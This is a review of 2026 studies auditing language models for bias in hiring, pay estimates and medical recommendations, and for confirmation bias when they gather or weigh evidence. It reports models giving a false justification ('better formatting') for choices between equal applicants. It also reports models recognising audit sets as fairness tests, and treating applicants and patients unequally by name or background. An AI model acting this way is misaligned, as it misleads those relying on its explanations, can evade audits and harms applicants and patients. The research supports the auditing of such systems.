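A model could associate women with weddings and still assess a female manager fairly. A real application contains far more information than a list of words, and the model may have learned to ignore the association in that setting. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that earlier studies found little correlation between bias scores for embeddings and bias in the systems built on them.

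The researchers tested whether GPT-4's word associations were linked to its decisions by giving it the word-sorting test and the matching decision in the same prompt. Each one-point increase in the association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by 2.68. For example, if the chance of such a decision were 50% at a score of 0, it would be about 73% at a score of 1. The word-sorting score also predicted decisions better than scores from OpenAI's embeddings did, and the researchers found the same advantage in a Llama 3 model.

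This evidence is weaker than it looks. A language model's earlier answers become part of the text it continues, so after writing "management – Ben" it may pick Ben for the management workshop because that fits its earlier answer. The decision tasks also closely resembled the word lists, as Bai and colleagues recognize. The experiment shows that biased associations and biased decisions can occur together when the tasks are nearly the same, but it provides little evidence about how a model would judge a full CV uploaded by a recruiter.

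Hiring studies provide some further support. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs Applied to Recruitment*, tested six small models and found that job advertisements with words such as "competitive" lowered female candidates' recommendation scores. They also report embedding tests with *d* between 1.01 and 1.45. The two results are consistent, but they don't show that the associations in the embeddings caused the lower scores, and *d* doesn't measure how strong an association is.

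A better test would be to weaken an association inside a model and check whether its decisions change. An employer can already test the decisions directly with a paired audit, by submitting applications that are identical except for a cue such as the name.

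## Do current language models treat equal applicants unequally?

A paired audit compares how two applications are treated when they differ only in a cue such as the name. Economists devised the method for field experiments on human employers. It suits language models because researchers can run tens of thousands of pairs without wasting recruiters' time. But the large audits of 2026 disagree about whether the models favour any group and, if so, which ones.

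### Counting the split decisions

Suppose a model decides, one applicant at a time, whom to invite to a phone interview. If it says yes to both applicants in a pair, or no to both, the name made no difference. The gap depends only on the pairs that split:

gap = (pairs where only the white name gets a yes − pairs where only the Black name gets a yes) / all pairs

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, on 24,024 pairs of applicants, one with a white name and one with a Black name. Only the applicant with the white name got a yes in 953 pairs, and only the applicant with the Black name in 443. The difference of 510 pairs is a gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of white names. If race made no difference, each group would be favoured in about 698 of the 1,396 split pairs, with a standard deviation of about 19, so 953 is far too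 high to be chance.

This is again the selection-rate gap, but the applicants are matched, so differences in their qualifications cannot explain it. Because the gap is an average, it can hide how often a name changes the outcome, as it does for three of the models in the audit.

| Model | Split pairs | Yes for white name only | Yes for Black name only | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 1,396 (5.8%) | 953 | 443 | 2.12 points for white names |
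| Llama-3.1-8B | 3,643 (15.2%) | 1,460 | 2,183 | 3.01 points for Black names |
| Gemma-4-31B | 547 (2.3%) | 193 | 354 | 0.67 points for Black names |

Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave the two names different answers in 15% of pairs, but most of these differences cancelled out in the average. Some may come from quirks of particular names rather than race. An auditor could check by pairing two white names and counting how often the answers differ.

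### A reversal after 2023

Gao and colleagues used 6,006 real American advertisements for entry-level jobs and invented four pairs of applicants for each. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender. The researchers tested 14 models from eight companies, released between May 2023 and April 2026.

Of the 14 models, only GPT-3.5-turbo favoured white names. Seven of the 13 later models clearly favoured Black names, by 0.61 to 3.01 points. Gemini-2.5-flash and Grok-4.1-fast showed a gap of about 0.4 points in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. The correction is needed because 14 independent tests at the usual 5% level would produce at least one false positive about half the time, even if no model were biased. The other four models showed no detectable gap.

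The results for gender were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points. Of the 12 later models with results for gender, ten favoured women and two showed no gap. The largest gap in favour of women was 5.80 points, for Claude 3 Haiku.

There is strong evidence from 13 later models that they no longer favour white names, but the evidence about the older generation comes from a single model. Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in post-training caused the reversal, which is plausible, but they did not compare the same model before and after post-training. The gap also varied within a generation. Llama-3.3-70B, a larger relative of the model with the 3.01-point gap, had a gap of 0.16 points, too small to distinguish from zero. In OpenAI's models, the gap went from 2.12 points in favour of white names to 0.61 points in favour of Black names with GPT-4o-mini in 2024, and there was no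 detectable gap with GPT-5.4-mini in 2026.

Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, found a similar bias using a different method. They gave nine models pairs of equally qualified résumés and required them to pick one. The models generally favored white men least, though GPT-5 chose almost evenly between the groups. When the models could declare a tie but still chose an applicant, their explanations sometimes described the two as equally qualified and then gave a false reason for the choice, such as "better formatting".

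A model that favours Black names treats equal applicants unequally, just as GPT-3.5-turbo did, and Gao and colleagues count both as failures. An employer could openly choose to correct for past disadvantage, but here the preference came with the software, and its size depended on which version the employer bought.

### Five recent models and three kinds of decision

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether audits disagree because they use different question formats. Lukk's earlier study of charitable aid had found that models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time but penalized some of them when ranking requests side by side.

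To see whether this happens elsewhere, Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests to five models: Kimi K3, Qwen3.5-397B, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra. The requests covered job applications, consumer credit files and emergency patients. Each field had 12 basic profiles, which appeared under 40 names signalling different races and genders. The models rated a profile from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision about it, or ranked four profiles.

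The researchers compared Black, Hispanic and Asian names with white ones, and women's names with men's. They made these four comparisons in three fields and three formats, and none of the 36 results was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. They also did not find the reversal between rating and ranking.

This contradicts Gao and colleagues' findings less than it seems to. In hiring, the five models rated Black names 0.047 points higher on the five-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.092). The difference is in the same direction as in the larger audit, but too small to pass the stricter threshold. Both studies included Qwen3.5-397B. It favoured Black names by 1.04 percentage points in the 24,024 interview decisions and by 0.03 standard deviations in the ratings, though the latter difference was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

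One of Vohra and Ravikiran's checks shows how easily an audit can go wrong. When they reworded the rating instructions, the models seemed to rate applications with Black names 0.32 points lower. But they had scheduled this check in a way that put Black names on weaker applications. When they compared names on the same applications, the difference shrank to 0.01 points.

### When the test is obvious

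In some of the rankings, the four applications were identical except for the names. The instructions allowed ties, and the models tied all of these sets. They also tied every set in which the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood.

In a separate session, the researchers showed the models the earlier requests and asked what each had been for. In their own words, the models described 89% of the sets with different racial groups as tests of fairness or bias, and also 89% of the sets in which only the hobby or neighbourhood varied. We therefore cannot tell whether the models tied the applications because they recognized a test or because the texts were the same. Either way, the ties are little evidence of how a model treats real applicants, who do not submit identical files.

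Vohra and Ravikiran also built disguised sets. Each contained four applications of different quality, and across the sets every racial group appeared equally often at each level of quality and in each position, so any consistent difference between groups in average rank would come from the names. The main ranking results come from these sets because the models described only 2% of them as fairness tests.

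When the question was multiple-choice, the models identified the disguised sets as fairness tests 70% of the time. But they also did so 74% of the time for similar sets in which the names did not differ by race or gender, so the options evidently suggested the answer. Without the options, the models never described an application shown on its own as a fairness test. Gao and colleagues showed their models one applicant at a time, so recognition of the test is unlikely to explain their results.

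### What the null result rules out

A study can fail to find a difference because there is none or because the study is too small to detect it. To distinguish between these, Vohra and Ravikiran used the gaps from the charitable-aid study as a benchmark. Those gaps were 0.090 rating points and 0.067 ranking positions, and the second is equivalent to losing one place in every 15 rankings.

In all three fields, the ratings rule out a difference of 0.090 points or more. The first results for rankings of job applicants were too imprecise, so the researchers added 600 sets after seeing them. The combined data rule out a penalty of more than 0.052 positions for Black names. The rankings could reliably detect only penalties of at least 0.132 positions in lending and 0.232 in triage, so a penalty of 0.067 positions could have been missed in either field.

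As a further check, the researchers added artificial disparities to the triage rankings. They estimated an added disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not distinguish added disparities of 0.05 and 0.10 from zero.

In yes-or-no hiring decisions, profiles with Black names had a success rate 0.2 percentage points lower than those with white names, with an interval from 0.5 points lower to 0.2 points higher. An average disadvantage of more than half a point is unlikely for these models and profiles. A half-point disadvantage would still mean 500 fewer interviews for every 100,000 applicants with Black names.

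The bounds cover only the effect of names. A model whose decisions don't depend on names may still rate applicants lower for writing in African American English. The bounds are also averages over five models and 12 profiles per field, so they could miss a preference in one model or one occupation. None of the five models is among the strongest available by December 2026.

### How format and order affect the result

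A model's preference can also show up in its scores but not in its yes-or-no decisions. For *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) built 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India by adding or removing qualifications mentioned in the job descriptions. Four models with downloadable weights (MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B) judged the résumés in six formats: a yes-or-no decision, a mark out of 5, a score out of 100, a checklist of qualifications, a choice between two résumés and a ranking of four.

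Every model gave résumés a lower score out of 100 in at least 13 of the 14 jobs when three required qualifications were removed. The yes-or-no decisions changed much less. Nemotron shortlisted the weakened résumé less often in only two jobs, while DeepSeek did so in 12. For one software job, MiniMax's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5, but the model shortlisted both the original and weakened résumés every time.

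If losing three required qualifications does not change a decision, a different surname is unlikely to change it either. An audit that uses yes-or-no questions therefore needs borderline applications, or it may miss a gap that would appear in the model's scores. However, the same score means different things in different models. The cut-off that best matched a model's own yes-or-no decisions was 53 for MiniMax and 73 for DeepSeek.

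The order of the résumés affected the models' choices. All four models chose the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second, and Nemotron and DeepSeek chose it less than half the time when it came first. In rankings of four résumés, the strongest did best when it was presented last.

Vohra and Ravikiran found the opposite in their five models, where the first applicant gained 0.11 positions, or one place in every nine rankings. That advantage was 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest difference between groups was 0.049. Order probably matters at least as much as race or gender, but the study was not precise enough to establish that it matters more. The two studies tested different models, so an employer can't assume that its own software favours either end of the list.

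Order effects can also lead a model to treat groups unequally. Surnames from one community may cluster in part of the alphabet, so a model that reads applications in alphabetical order could favour or penalize that community without responding to the names themselves. Averaging the rankings from several shuffled lists would reduce this risk.

### Caste surnames and invented names

Most audits use American names. Roy and colleagues also compared Indian surnames associated with the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, groups that the Indian constitution protects, with other surnames. They found no significant difference in scores or shortlisting.

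Scores for the same résumé sometimes differed sharply by surname. GPT-OSS-120B gave one weakened software résumé 55 points under the name "Pooja Nadar" and 78 under "Pooja Duraisamy". The study classed Nadar as a Scheduled Caste or Tribe surname. The researchers picked out such examples after the scoring and found others in the opposite direction. The examples are therefore evidence of instability more than of caste bias, though an applicant who loses 23 points because of a surname has reason to complain either way.

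The researchers then tried 400 first names associated with white, Black, Hispanic, Asian and South Asian people. Three models showed no significant differences, but Nemotron showed 29. Its median score for the same orthopaedic surgeon's résumé was 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names. The paper's summary that there was "little or no bias" in any model fits the other three better than Nemotron.

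Roy and colleagues also asked the models to invent names for people in various jobs. Women's names made up less than 0.3% of the names for orthopaedic surgeons and more than 91% of the names for gynaecologists. Scheduled Caste and Tribe surnames made up 8% to 11% of the total, although these groups are about 29% of India's population. Yet three of the four models showed no significant name effect when they scored résumés against a job description. A strong association in what a model writes is therefore a poor predictor of how it will score an applicant, at least when it has a full résumé and clear criteria.

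### When the wording changes along with the name

Real résumés contain cues to gender and race besides the name. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 public résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. The versions had the same work history, education and skills but differed in name, title, pronouns and affiliations. They also described the applicant differently, using words such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women.

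Five models estimated a salary for each version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter under time pressure and once in the role of a senior expert with fairness training. The average estimate was 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the men's versions, or $756 to $2,715 a year, across all ten combinations of model and role. Differences between racial groups were much less consistent.

To find out how much of this came from the applicant's identity, the researchers swapped the descriptions in 300 of the résumés, so that some men had the wording from the women's versions and some women had the wording from the men's. The table shows how much each change raised the salary estimate. An asterisk marks effects too small to distinguish from zero.

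| Model | Role | Man's name, title and pronouns | Wording from the men's versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Recruiter | −0.41%* | +1.03% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Senior expert | −0.19%* | +1.49% |
| DeepSeek | Recruiter | +1.47% | +1.03% |
| DeepSeek | Senior expert | +0.45%* | +1.51% |
| Llama | Recruiter | +1.33% | +2.34% |
| Llama | Senior expert | +1.99% | +1.68% |
| Mistral | Recruiter | +1.19% | +2.48% |
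| Mistral | Senior expert | +0.47%* | +2.85% |

The wording raised the estimate in all eight cases, and identity alone raised it in four. Where identity had a detectable effect, it accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap. The headline figure of up to 2.82% is therefore larger than the change these models make to a salary because the applicant is a woman.

The effect of the wording is harder to judge. Some phrases in the men's versions, such as "senior manager" and "board committee chair", suggest more senior work, so even a fair recruiter might offer more. But if men and women with the same experience tend to describe it differently, a model that rewards one style will still offer them different pay, because the wording acts as a proxy for gender.

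Which group a model favours can also depend on the kind of output. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.1 favoured women by 2.12 points when deciding whom to interview. In the experiment with swapped wording, a DeepSeek model acting as a recruiter gave higher salaries to men. The two studies may have used different versions of DeepSeek, but their results are compatible because choosing interviewees and estimating pay are different tasks. Keita and colleagues make the same point about work by Karvonen and Marks, which found that interview decisions favoured Black and female candidates.

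One possible explanation is that a model asked to estimate a salary predicts what the market pays, and women are often paid less for comparable work. Even an accurate prediction could do harm. If employers used it to set salaries, new pay records would repeat the old gap and seem to confirm the prediction.

Keita and colleagues also asked for lists of suitable jobs. The lists for the men's and women's versions of a résumé had few titles in common, mostly because answers vary even when the request is the same. In a small test with eight résumés, the overlap between GPT-4o-mini's lists was 52% when it received exactly the same request twice, compared with 53% between lists for men and women. Auditors could mistake this ordinary variation for strong evidence of stereotyping. The first suggestion was a managerial job slightly more often for men, by 0.5 to 2.0 percentage points, which is a clearer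 sign of bias, though the leadership phrases in the men's versions could also explain it.

Several of the models were old by the time the study appeared in November 2026. OpenAI had already retired GPT-3.5, and GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024. The study therefore supports the claim that wording and output can change an audit's result better than it supports the claim that current models underpay women.

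### Patients with the same symptoms

The largest gaps appear in medical studies, where researchers usually state a patient's background outright. Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, repeating each with 32 different patient backgrounds but the same clinical details, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), the models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and more often advised no further tests for low-income patients.

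*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports from the same study that the models recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times more often for some LGBTQIA+ groups than for others. The models also recommended urgent care or invasive procedures more often for patients described as Black or homeless. Clinical guidelines did not justify these differences. Unnecessary care can harm patients, since a procedure carries risks and a psychiatric referral can distract from the illness that brought them to hospital.

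These results seem to conflict with those of Vohra and Ravikiran, who found that triage ratings for Black and white names differed by only 0.003 points out of 5. But the two studies used different models and different cues. Vohra and Ravikiran used names, while Omar and colleagues used explicit labels, including income, housing and sexuality, which a name does not reveal. Hospital records often contain this information, so the tests with labels are closer to the input a medical model would receive.

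Newer models have not clearly solved the problem in medicine. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *New Model, Old Risks?*, repeated the test on GPT-5 with 500 emergency cases. GPT-5 showed no improvement over GPT-4o and seemed worse on several measures. The trend towards neutrality in hiring decisions made by OpenAI's models did not appear in this test, though GPT-5 is no longer a recent model.

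Effects can be much smaller in other medical tasks. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* covers 25,380 assessments of dental X-rays. On a five-point scale, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated women's prognosis 0.043 points better than men's, while Gemini 2.5 Flash rated it 0.014 points worse. GPT-5.4's recommendations did not differ by sex. With so many assessments, differences too small to matter to a patient can still be statistically significant, so the size of an effect is more informative than its significance.

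The direction of bias can also change between tasks within one model. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models and found that Qwen recommended transferring uninsured patients more often but judged that women needed less pain medication. So a hospital would have to test its chosen model on the specific decision it plans to delegate.

### Can the models tell who is better qualified?

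A model that chose at random would pass every paired audit, so Castleman and colleagues separately tested whether models choose the better applicant. They generated résumés that met the stated requirements of 186 job advertisements, then removed one to three required qualifications or added one to three preferred ones. In each resulting pair, one applicant had all of the other's qualifications and at least one more, so the right choice did not depend on a recruiter's opinion.

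Other pairs had the same qualifications but different signals of race and gender. For these pairs, the right answer was to decline to choose. The table gives results for software engineering jobs.

| Model | Chose the better-qualified applicant | Declined to choose between equals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 94% | 98% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 18% |
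| Llama 3.3 70B | 72% | 96% |

Llama 3.3 70B looks almost perfectly fair if an auditor checks only pairs of equal applicants. But it also called many unequal pairs ties, so an employer who relied on it would often miss the stronger applicant. Gemma 3 12B nearly always found the better applicant when there was one, but it usually picked someone even when the two were equal.

The models had the most trouble when applicants differed only slightly. When the difference was a single qualification, Claude Sonnet 4 chose correctly in 87% to 93% of pairs, depending on which model had written the résumés, and GPT-4o-mini in only 50% to 59%. Castleman and colleagues suspect that such close calls are common in competitive hiring. Most models rarely chose the weaker applicant, and in the typical model 93% of the errors were failures to choose. These failures do less harm if a person then reads both files,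 but not if the employer breaks the tie at random.

On pairs of real résumés from an online forum, the models chose correctly about nine percentage points less often on average. Llama 3.3 70B got only 43% of those pairs right. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and larger and newer ones generally did better, so current models may well make fewer such mistakes.

Even a perfect score would show only that a model can apply the criteria in a job advertisement. Castleman and colleagues treat every listed qualification as relevant to the job. If an employer asks for a degree that the work does not require, a model that always picks the graduate will pass the test and still reject people who could do the job.

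## Do language models look for evidence that they are wrong?

The hiring audits gave each model a complete file to judge. A model can also gather the evidence itself. It can ask questions, request documents, run searches and decide when it has enough. If its first guess is wrong, it may never collect the facts that would show the error, or it may collect them and not change its answer.

### Wason's puzzle as a test for models

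In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) turned Wason's number puzzle into a game for language models. Each game opens with three whole numbers that fit a hidden rule. These numbers always fit three other plausible rules too, so the model can't identify the right rule from them alone. In each of 45 rounds, the model states its best guess at the rule, proposes three new numbers, and learns whether they fit. The researchers ran 80 games with each model.

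Suppose the opening numbers are −9, 55 and −71, the hidden rule is that the middle number is the largest, and the model guesses that all three numbers must be odd. If the model tests 3, 9, 5, the answer is "yes", which is consistent with its guess. Testing 2, 8, 4 also gets a "yes", but these numbers are even, so the guess must be wrong. The researchers call 3, 9, 5 a compatible test and 2, 8, 4 an incompatible one. Like Wason, they measure confirmation bias by the ratio of incompatible to compatible tests, which is low when the model mostly tests numbers that fit its guess.

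They tested eleven models. This counts three Qwen3 models twice, because each ran with and without a reasoning mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. All eleven had ratios below 1, from 0.14 to 0.72, and the models found the rule in 6% to 73% of games. Models with higher ratios tended to succeed more often, as Wason's students did.

The table shows the results for Qwen3-32B, including two instructions that the researchers borrowed from experiments on people.

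| Qwen3-32B | Games solved | Incompatible tests per compatible test |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 33% | 0.50 |
| No reasoning, told to consider opposites | 36% | 0.63 |
| No reasoning, told to track two rules | 10% | 0.46 |
| Reasoning | 41% | 0.14 |
| Reasoning, told to consider opposites | 61% | 0.54 |
| Reasoning, told to track two rules | 60% | 0.77 |

Reasoning raised the success rate of all three Qwen3 models but lowered their ratios, so the improvement did not come from testing their guesses harder in this sense. They may have chosen better compatible tests, such as 9, 5, 3 in the example, which fits the guess but gets a "no". Klayman and Ha's objection to Wason applies here too, so a low ratio is not always a fault. Jhaveri and colleagues reply that the hidden rules in their games are generally broad, which makes compatible tests less useful.

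### Instructions and training

The first instruction is to pick one property of the model's last three numbers and construct a new set that is opposite in that respect. The second is to describe two rules, the hidden one and its complement, with each answer labeled as an example of one or the other instead of "yes" or "no".

Among the six models that used reasoning, success rose from 42% to 56%, averaged over both instructions. Among the five that did not, considering opposites raised average success from 19% to 25%, but tracking two rules lowered it to 13%. More incompatible tests can't explain all of the improvement. When the model QwQ-32B considered opposites, its success rate rose from 50% to 59%, while its ratio barely changed, from 0.36 to 0.37.

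A model can also learn the habit through training. Jhaveri and colleagues recorded the tests that Qwen3-32B chose when told to consider opposites, and trained the smaller Qwen3-8B to imitate them without the instruction. This almost tripled the smaller model's success rate and more than doubled its ratio. Models trained on their own outputs from the number game also improved at a different puzzle, working out which objects switch on a machine, but they improved less than when they were given an instruction written for that puzzle.

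The same kind of training helped Qwen3-8B with competition mathematics. When the researchers told it that its answer was wrong and let it retry up to five times, it solved 60% of one set of problems, compared with 33% before the training. The larger model's gains were too small to distinguish from chance. However, the researchers pointed out each error in this test, whereas a lender's assistant would have to notice its own errors.

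Most of these models were old by late 2026, and the best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved 73% of the games without special instruction. The experiment is more useful for showing that models can be taught a habit of testing than for estimating how often current models lack it.

### Seeing the evidence but keeping the answer

In the number game, the difficulty is choosing what to test. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) instead supplies the evidence and measures whether models change their conclusions. For example, a model might be told that objects of a certain kind normally have some property and that a particular object is of that kind, and conclude that the object has the property. The next message either supports this conclusion or reveals that the object is an exception. Nonsense names prevent the model from relying on remembered facts, and a program works out the correct answer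 after each message.

The researchers compared a model's accuracy after messages that supported its current "yes" with its accuracy after messages that defeated it. On general rules with exceptions, GPT-5.1 was right about 97% of the time after a supporting message and 3.5% of the time after a defeating one. The gap was 67 percentage points for GPT-5-mini and 9 for Gemma-4-31B. On problems about categories that inherit properties from larger categories, the gap was smaller for both GPT models but larger for Gemma-4-31B. Of the ten model set-ups tested, five had a smaller gap on these problems and five had a larger one.

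The same gap would appear if a model tended to repeat its last answer or answer "yes" to everything, or if it misinterpreted the new message. Sadhu and colleagues could check for misinterpretation because they also asked whether each message strengthened or weakened the conclusion. GPT-5-mini correctly classified 95.4% of the defeating messages as weakening the conclusion, but gave the right conclusion after only 20.3% of them. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 85.1% and 14.9%. So when an assistant's notes state that a document weakens the case for refusing credit, a credit officer can't assume that the assistant took the document into account.

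The order of the questions affected both correct labeling and the measured bias. Gemma-4-31B's accuracy at recognizing a defeating message fell from 97% to 26% when the researchers asked about the message's effect before asking for the conclusion. A Gemma model that had shown no gap in the original order showed a 26-point gap in the reverse order.

Reasoning reduced the gap for Qwen3-32B from 67 points to less than one. But GPT-5-mini is also a reasoning model, and its gap was 67 points. The study tested no other reasoning configurations, so it can't show which result is typical.

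### Where a search goes wrong

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, combined the two tasks by having ten models both find the evidence and draw a conclusion from it. In their test of confirmation bias, the models had to identify the author of an invented work. Three documents from the time named the real author, three later ones named someone else, and the rest were irrelevant. A search returned up to three titles with short extracts, and the model could then open a document in full. It could search or open documents a total of eight times before it had to answer.

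In half of the trials, the user guessed the wrong author, said they were unsure, and asked the model to check. The researchers compared each model's accuracy with and without this suggestion, excluding Claude Fable 5 because too many of its responses were missing. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable loss of accuracy. The other six models showed a detectable loss, and the table shows how often those six found and opened at least one document that named the real author.

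| Model | Accuracy lost (points) | Found contrary evidence, without → with suggestion | Opened it, without → with suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 76.0% → 20.5% | 75.5% → 20.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 75.5% → 34.5% | 75.5% → 33.0% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 75.5% → 66.0% | 58.0% → 25.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 75.5% → 75.0% | 74.5% → 67.5% |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 75.5% → 75.3% | 75.5% → 73.7% |
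| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 75.3% → 75.4% | 75.3% → 74.4% |

The two GPT-5.6 models mostly failed to find the contrary evidence. Luna included the suggested name in 79% of its searches, compared with 14% when the user suggested nobody. Because the search tool matched keywords, it returned documents about that person. Including the name doesn't necessarily mean that Luna favoured the suggestion, since searching for a name is a natural way to check it. Klayman and Ha call this approach a positive test strategy. It fails here because a search for the wrong author rarely finds the right one.

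Qwen3-Next usually found the contrary documents but did not open them. MiniMax, GLM-5 and Haiku opened them almost as often as before and still gave more wrong answers. In trials where MiniMax had opened a document naming the real author, it named the wrong author 45% of the time when the user had suggested that wrong name, and 23% of the time otherwise.

These failures need different remedies. Xiao and Yu told the models to search for evidence against the leading hypothesis before answering. Sol regained 40 of the 42 points it had lost, and Luna regained 30. GLM-5 also gained 30 points, although it opened contrary evidence barely more often than before, so the instruction must have changed how it used what it read. MiniMax opened contrary evidence more often but became 10.5 points less accurate. A milder instruction, to open at least one source for each candidate, made MiniMax 12.5 points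 less accurate and did little for Qwen3-Next.

Xiao and Yu describe these trials, which covered only six models, as exploratory. Still, the trials show that a log in which an assistant opened documents on both sides is poor evidence that it reached a better decision. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested general warnings on three older models. The warnings greatly reduced the models' tendency to pick whichever option came first, but made biases in judging probabilities slightly worse.

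The main result may not show confirmation bias, because the wrong guess came from the user and a model might have adopted it out of deference. When Xiao and Yu asked the models to state their own hypothesis before searching, no model's accuracy fell detectably, and GLM-5's rose. But the models had little basis for a guess about invented authors, and a guess with some evidence behind it might be harder to give up. The practical risk for an office is similar either way, because a caseworker who asks an assistant to check whether an applicant is hiding a debt has supplied the hypothesis.

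The order of search results had an effect even without a suggestion. In a related test, Xiao and Yu changed only which of two conflicting documents came first. Putting the misleading one first increased wrong answers by 7.6 to 66 percentage points in nine models. When the models received all the evidence in full at the start, order made a detectable difference for only one of the ten. This setup also removed the need to search and choose what to open, so we can't tell which change mattered. Still, if a file is short, a lender would probably do better to supply all of it than to let the model pick pages.

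A record of earlier searches can also keep a model on an unproductive line of search. The researchers gave nine models a record of either ten searches that followed a dead end or ten irrelevant searches, with both records about the same length. Qwen3-Next switched to a productive line of search in 87% of trials after the irrelevant record but in only 23.5% after the dead end. Seven of the other models also switched less often after the dead end, by 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points. In a separate comparison, describing the earlier work as the model's own rather than someone else's made no detectable difference.

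### Emergency triage

In hospital emergency departments, a nurse questions each new patient and decides how urgent the case is. Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, tested six models on this task using a five-level American scale, on which 1 is the most urgent. They measured agreement with the correct levels by

κ = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared error if the same answers were matched to patients at random)

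A perfect score is 1, and a model that puts everyone at level 3 scores 0. Squaring gives large mistakes more weight, so confusing level 1 with level 5 counts sixteen times as much as confusing it with level 2. If all five levels are equally common in both sets of answers, someone who is one level off for 40% of patients and right about the rest scores 0.9.

With complete hospital records, the models scored between 0.59 and 0.70. The researchers then used other software to turn such records into 425 conversations between a nurse and a patient, and asked the models for a level at five points in each. All six models did worse with the conversations than with the records. They also did about as well after the first four turns, which cover the patient's main complaint, as after the whole conversation. Fifty conversations written by emergency clinicians gave similar results.

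In another test, the models could choose when to commit to an answer. Three clinicians did the same exercise on 50 of the simulated conversations. The best model, Gemma-4-31B, scored 0.295, while the clinicians scored between 0.887 and 0.943. The clinicians tended to wait longer before deciding. Their scores show that the conversations contained enough information to answer correctly.

The models did notice much of that information. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 could list warning signs from the later turns, and they found more in the more urgent cases. But in the four models whose probabilities the researchers could inspect, the probability of the correct level fell as the conversation went on, typically to between a half and a sixth of its value after the opening complaint.

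Srirag and colleagues call this anchoring on the complaint. Removing the complaint lowered the scores, while removing later turns made almost no difference. But when they moved the complaint to the end of the conversation, the final scores recovered completely. Each prompt contained only the conversation so far, so the model could not see its own earlier answers. Shuffling all the turns did change the scores, so order matters to some extent. But the models seem mainly to give the complaint too much weight wherever it appears, rather than to stick to a first guess, so asking them to reconsider their first guess might not correct the problem.

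The researchers turned off extended reasoning in the main runs, which could have put the models at a disadvantage. When they turned it on, the scores still levelled off after the complaint, and only the smallest Gemma model improved slightly. Reasoning had closed the gap for Qwen3-32B in a logic exercise, but it did little to help in a medical conversation.

*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 20 difficult cases of blood cancer in three rounds. Each model had to request test results one at a time. The models obtained 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the last, often leaving genetic results unread. Models that requested more of the information were generally more accurate.

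Of 323 first diagnoses that were not fully correct, 66% were still not fully correct at the end. That figure overstates how often the models persisted in their mistakes, because the last round required a more specific diagnosis, and half of the initially correct diagnoses were also not fully correct by then. The models varied greatly, from Claude Opus 4.5, which corrected all six of its early errors, to Qwen3 Next, which corrected one of 14. Where Braitsch and colleagues could read a model's full reasoning, 91% of it met a standard threshold for good clinical reasoning, so well-argued reasons are poor evidence that a model has requested all the information it needed.

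### Giving one role the job of disagreeing

Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, is designed to avoid committing to a diagnosis too early. DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) describes how a single language model plays five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, and another chooses tests that would distinguish between them. A third, called Dr. Challenger, looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. The fourth monitors costs, and the fifth checks the reasoning for consistency.

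Microsoft announced the system in 2025, when King and Nori (2025) reported in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* that it correctly diagnosed up to 85% of a set of published cases. The results published in *Science* in October 2026 are similar. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the system was right in 83% of very hard simulated cases, compared with 36% for physicians who could consult reference materials. These physicians were generalists (Revell, *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, 2026), so the comparison doesn't show how the system would do against specialists. The simulation also did not establish what would happen to patients, and a hospital study is planned, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

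Even so, the system has to request its evidence step by step and gets 83% of such cases right, which is strong evidence that language models can investigate. It is less clear how much Dr. Challenger contributes to that result. The comparison with physicians can't show this, because the system differs from them in many ways besides having Dr. Challenger.

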